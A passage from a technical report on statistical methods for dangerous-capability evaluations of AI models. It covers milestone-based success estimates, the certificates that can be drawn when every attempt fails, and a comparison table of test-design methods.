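None of these methods helps much with a task that the model almost never completes. Suppose a task has four steps, and the model completes each one 30 percent of the time if it has completed the ones before. It would complete the whole task in 0.8 percent of attempts, and 40 attempts would have a 72 percent chance of producing no successes. If the evaluator instead made ten attempts at each step, starting from the point where the previous step ends, the chance of at least one success at every step would be 89 percent.

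Phuong and colleagues (2024) introduced this milestone method in *Evaluating frontier models for dangerous capabilities*. The evaluator divides a task into ordered milestones, prepares a starting state for each, and measures how often the model gets from one to the next. Multiplying these conditional rates gives an estimate of the success rate for the whole task. Reliability engineers use a similar method to estimate the probability of rare failures.

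Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, prove that this estimate varies less than one from complete attempts when each milestone gets as many attempts as the whole task would have. They also tested it on ten tasks, with 100 attempts at each complete task and 100 at each milestone. Most tasks came from GAIA and involved a command line, Python code or logic puzzles. When a complete attempt counted as a success only if the model submitted the right answer at every milestone in order, the estimates were good, and only one task's true success rate lay outside the 97.5 percent confidence interval.

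Evaluators usually care only about the final answer. When Højmark and colleagues scored complete attempts that way, seven of the ten true success rates lay outside the interval, and the milestone method consistently underestimated the rate. The model had found routes to the answer that skipped milestones or reached them in a different order. In a crossword, for example, a solver can fill in the words in any order. The tasks in this study were unusually sequential, which should have favoured the method, so Højmark and colleagues expect larger errors in more complicated work such as fixing a large codebase.

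In a rule-out test, underestimating the success rate is more dangerous than overestimating it. An attacker can use any route that succeeds. Milestones are more useful for finding where a model gets stuck, and therefore which improvement would make it dangerous.

Phuong and colleagues had another method for milestones the model could not get past. At each step, the model proposes several actions, ordered by how likely it was to produce them, and an expert picks the first one that would make progress. If the expert picks the *i*th option, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). This factor is one half even when the first option is good, so a model that would complete ten easy steps every time would get an estimate of about 0.1 percent. Højmark and colleagues found that the method's estimates were too low for every task and had little relation to the true rates.

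### What failures at every milestone can certify

An attacker can try more than once, so the danger depends on what a failed attempt destroys. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what an evaluator can conclude when every attempt at every milestone fails. It counts each try at a single milestone as one attempt and calculates the risk that a campaign of *B* attempts completes the whole task.

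If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, it must pass all *k* milestones in a row. With a small success rate *p* at each milestone and *B* attempts in total, the risk is about *B* × *p*^*k*. If the model keeps the milestones it has passed, it needs only *k* successes in total, and the risk is about (*Bp*)^*k*/*k*!, which grows much faster with *B*.

They apply this to a task from Phuong and colleagues' study, in which two early Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. At 97.5 percent confidence, ten failures at a single milestone rule out only success rates above 31 percent. But the four rates could not plausibly all be that high, because a model would then almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 40 attempts. If the rates are equal, the 40 failures rule out any rate above 8.8 percent at the same confidence level, and the probability of four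 successes in a row at that rate is about 0.006 percent.

The results therefore rule out a completion risk above 1 percent for campaigns of up to 169 attempts if every failure resets the task. A computer-assisted calculation extends this to 185. If the model keeps its progress, the limit is only 10 attempts. More testing helps much less in that case:

| Failures at each of four milestones | Attempts certified if failures reset the task | Attempts certified if progress is kept |
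|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

An evaluator can also use the method to plan. To certify a risk of at most ε with error rate α, the number of attempts needed at each milestone is

*n* = ln(1/α) / (−*k* × ln(1 − (ε/*C*)^(1/*k*))).

Here *C* is *B* − *k* + 1 if failures reset the task, and the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *B* if progress is kept. For a campaign of 1,000 attempts, four milestones, a 1 percent risk and 95 percent confidence, the evaluation needs 13 attempts per milestone if failures reset the task and 1,069 if progress is kept. The model must fail every one of these evaluation attempts in both cases.

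The second case, where progress is kept, seems closer to many real attacks. A hacker with access to a network usually keeps it when the next step fails, and someone working in a laboratory can store intermediate products. An evaluator who is unsure which case applies should plan for the second.

The certificates also depend on an assumption that the evaluation does not test. The model's success rate from each prepared state must be at least as high as it would be if the model had reached that point by itself, whatever happened earlier in the campaign. This assumption fails if the prepared state lacks something useful that the model would have learned on the way, or if the model improves with practice. The certificates do not cover alternative routes either, a weakness that Højmark and colleagues found in the milestone method.

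Variation between setups can violate the assumption too. Suppose one setup in ten can complete both steps of a task every time and the others can never complete either. An evaluator who uses a new random setup for every attempt would measure a 10 percent success rate at each step and multiply the two to get 1 percent. But an attacker who picks one setup at random and keeps it has a 10 percent chance of completing the task.

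Certifying the same risk from complete runs alone would take about 61,000 runs without a success, compared with 40 attempts at single milestones. That difference shows how much the milestone method relies on its assumptions. Carmakers face a similar trade-off when they try to reduce road testing for automated driving. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the available shortcuts and found gaps or other serious shortcomings in all of them. None could fully replace tests on real roads. Milestones likewise work best as a supplement to complete runs, which can reveal routes that the milestones leave out. Preparing the starting states for milestone attempts also takes work that the trial counts do not include.

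### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs in advance | What it costs | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact power curve | A rate to reject and a rate at which the test should usually succeed | Almost nothing | Identical tasks and a known baseline |
| Simulation | The same, plus assumptions about how tasks and setups vary | Computing time and a detailed model of the design | Mixed tasks or several setups |
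| Sequential test | Two rates, two error limits and a cap | An uncertain finishing date | Expensive trials that need not run all at once |
| Prior-averaged power | Weights for the possible success rates | Agreement about the weights | Setting a budget |
| Pilot | Early access to the model | Extra trials and the loss of a plan made before testing | Checking costs, scoring and task difficulty |
| Milestones | Ordered steps, prepared starting states and a rule for what failures erase | Engineering time and strong assumptions | Long tasks that the model almost never completes |
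| Asimov formula | The same inputs as a power curve or simulation | One calculation per design | Comparing many designs |

An evaluator can combine these methods, for instance by using assurance to set a budget, choosing a two-batch design within it, and simulating that design with several levels of variation between setups.

The Asimov formula is useful at the start of this process, when there are too many possible designs to simulate. Suppose a planner wants to consider one to 20 setups, one to 50 trials per setup, five levels of variation between setups and ten pairs of success rates. Simulating each of these 50,000 combinations 10,000 times would require 500 million fits, which would take a single processor about six days at a thousandth of a second per fit. Using one Asimov data set for each combination would require only 50,000 fits, which would take about a minute.

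The Kullback–Leibler divergence in the formula also gives a quick estimate of the average number of trials a sequential test needs. In the SPRT example, the divergence is 0.0513, which means that the logarithm of R grows by an average of 0.0513 per trial when the model is harmless. Dividing the logarithm's average value at the end of the test by 0.0513 gives about 46 trials, while the exact average is 50.

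For a scan, errors of this size are acceptable as long as the good designs still rank near the top. The planner can then use exact calculations or simulation on the best ten or so.
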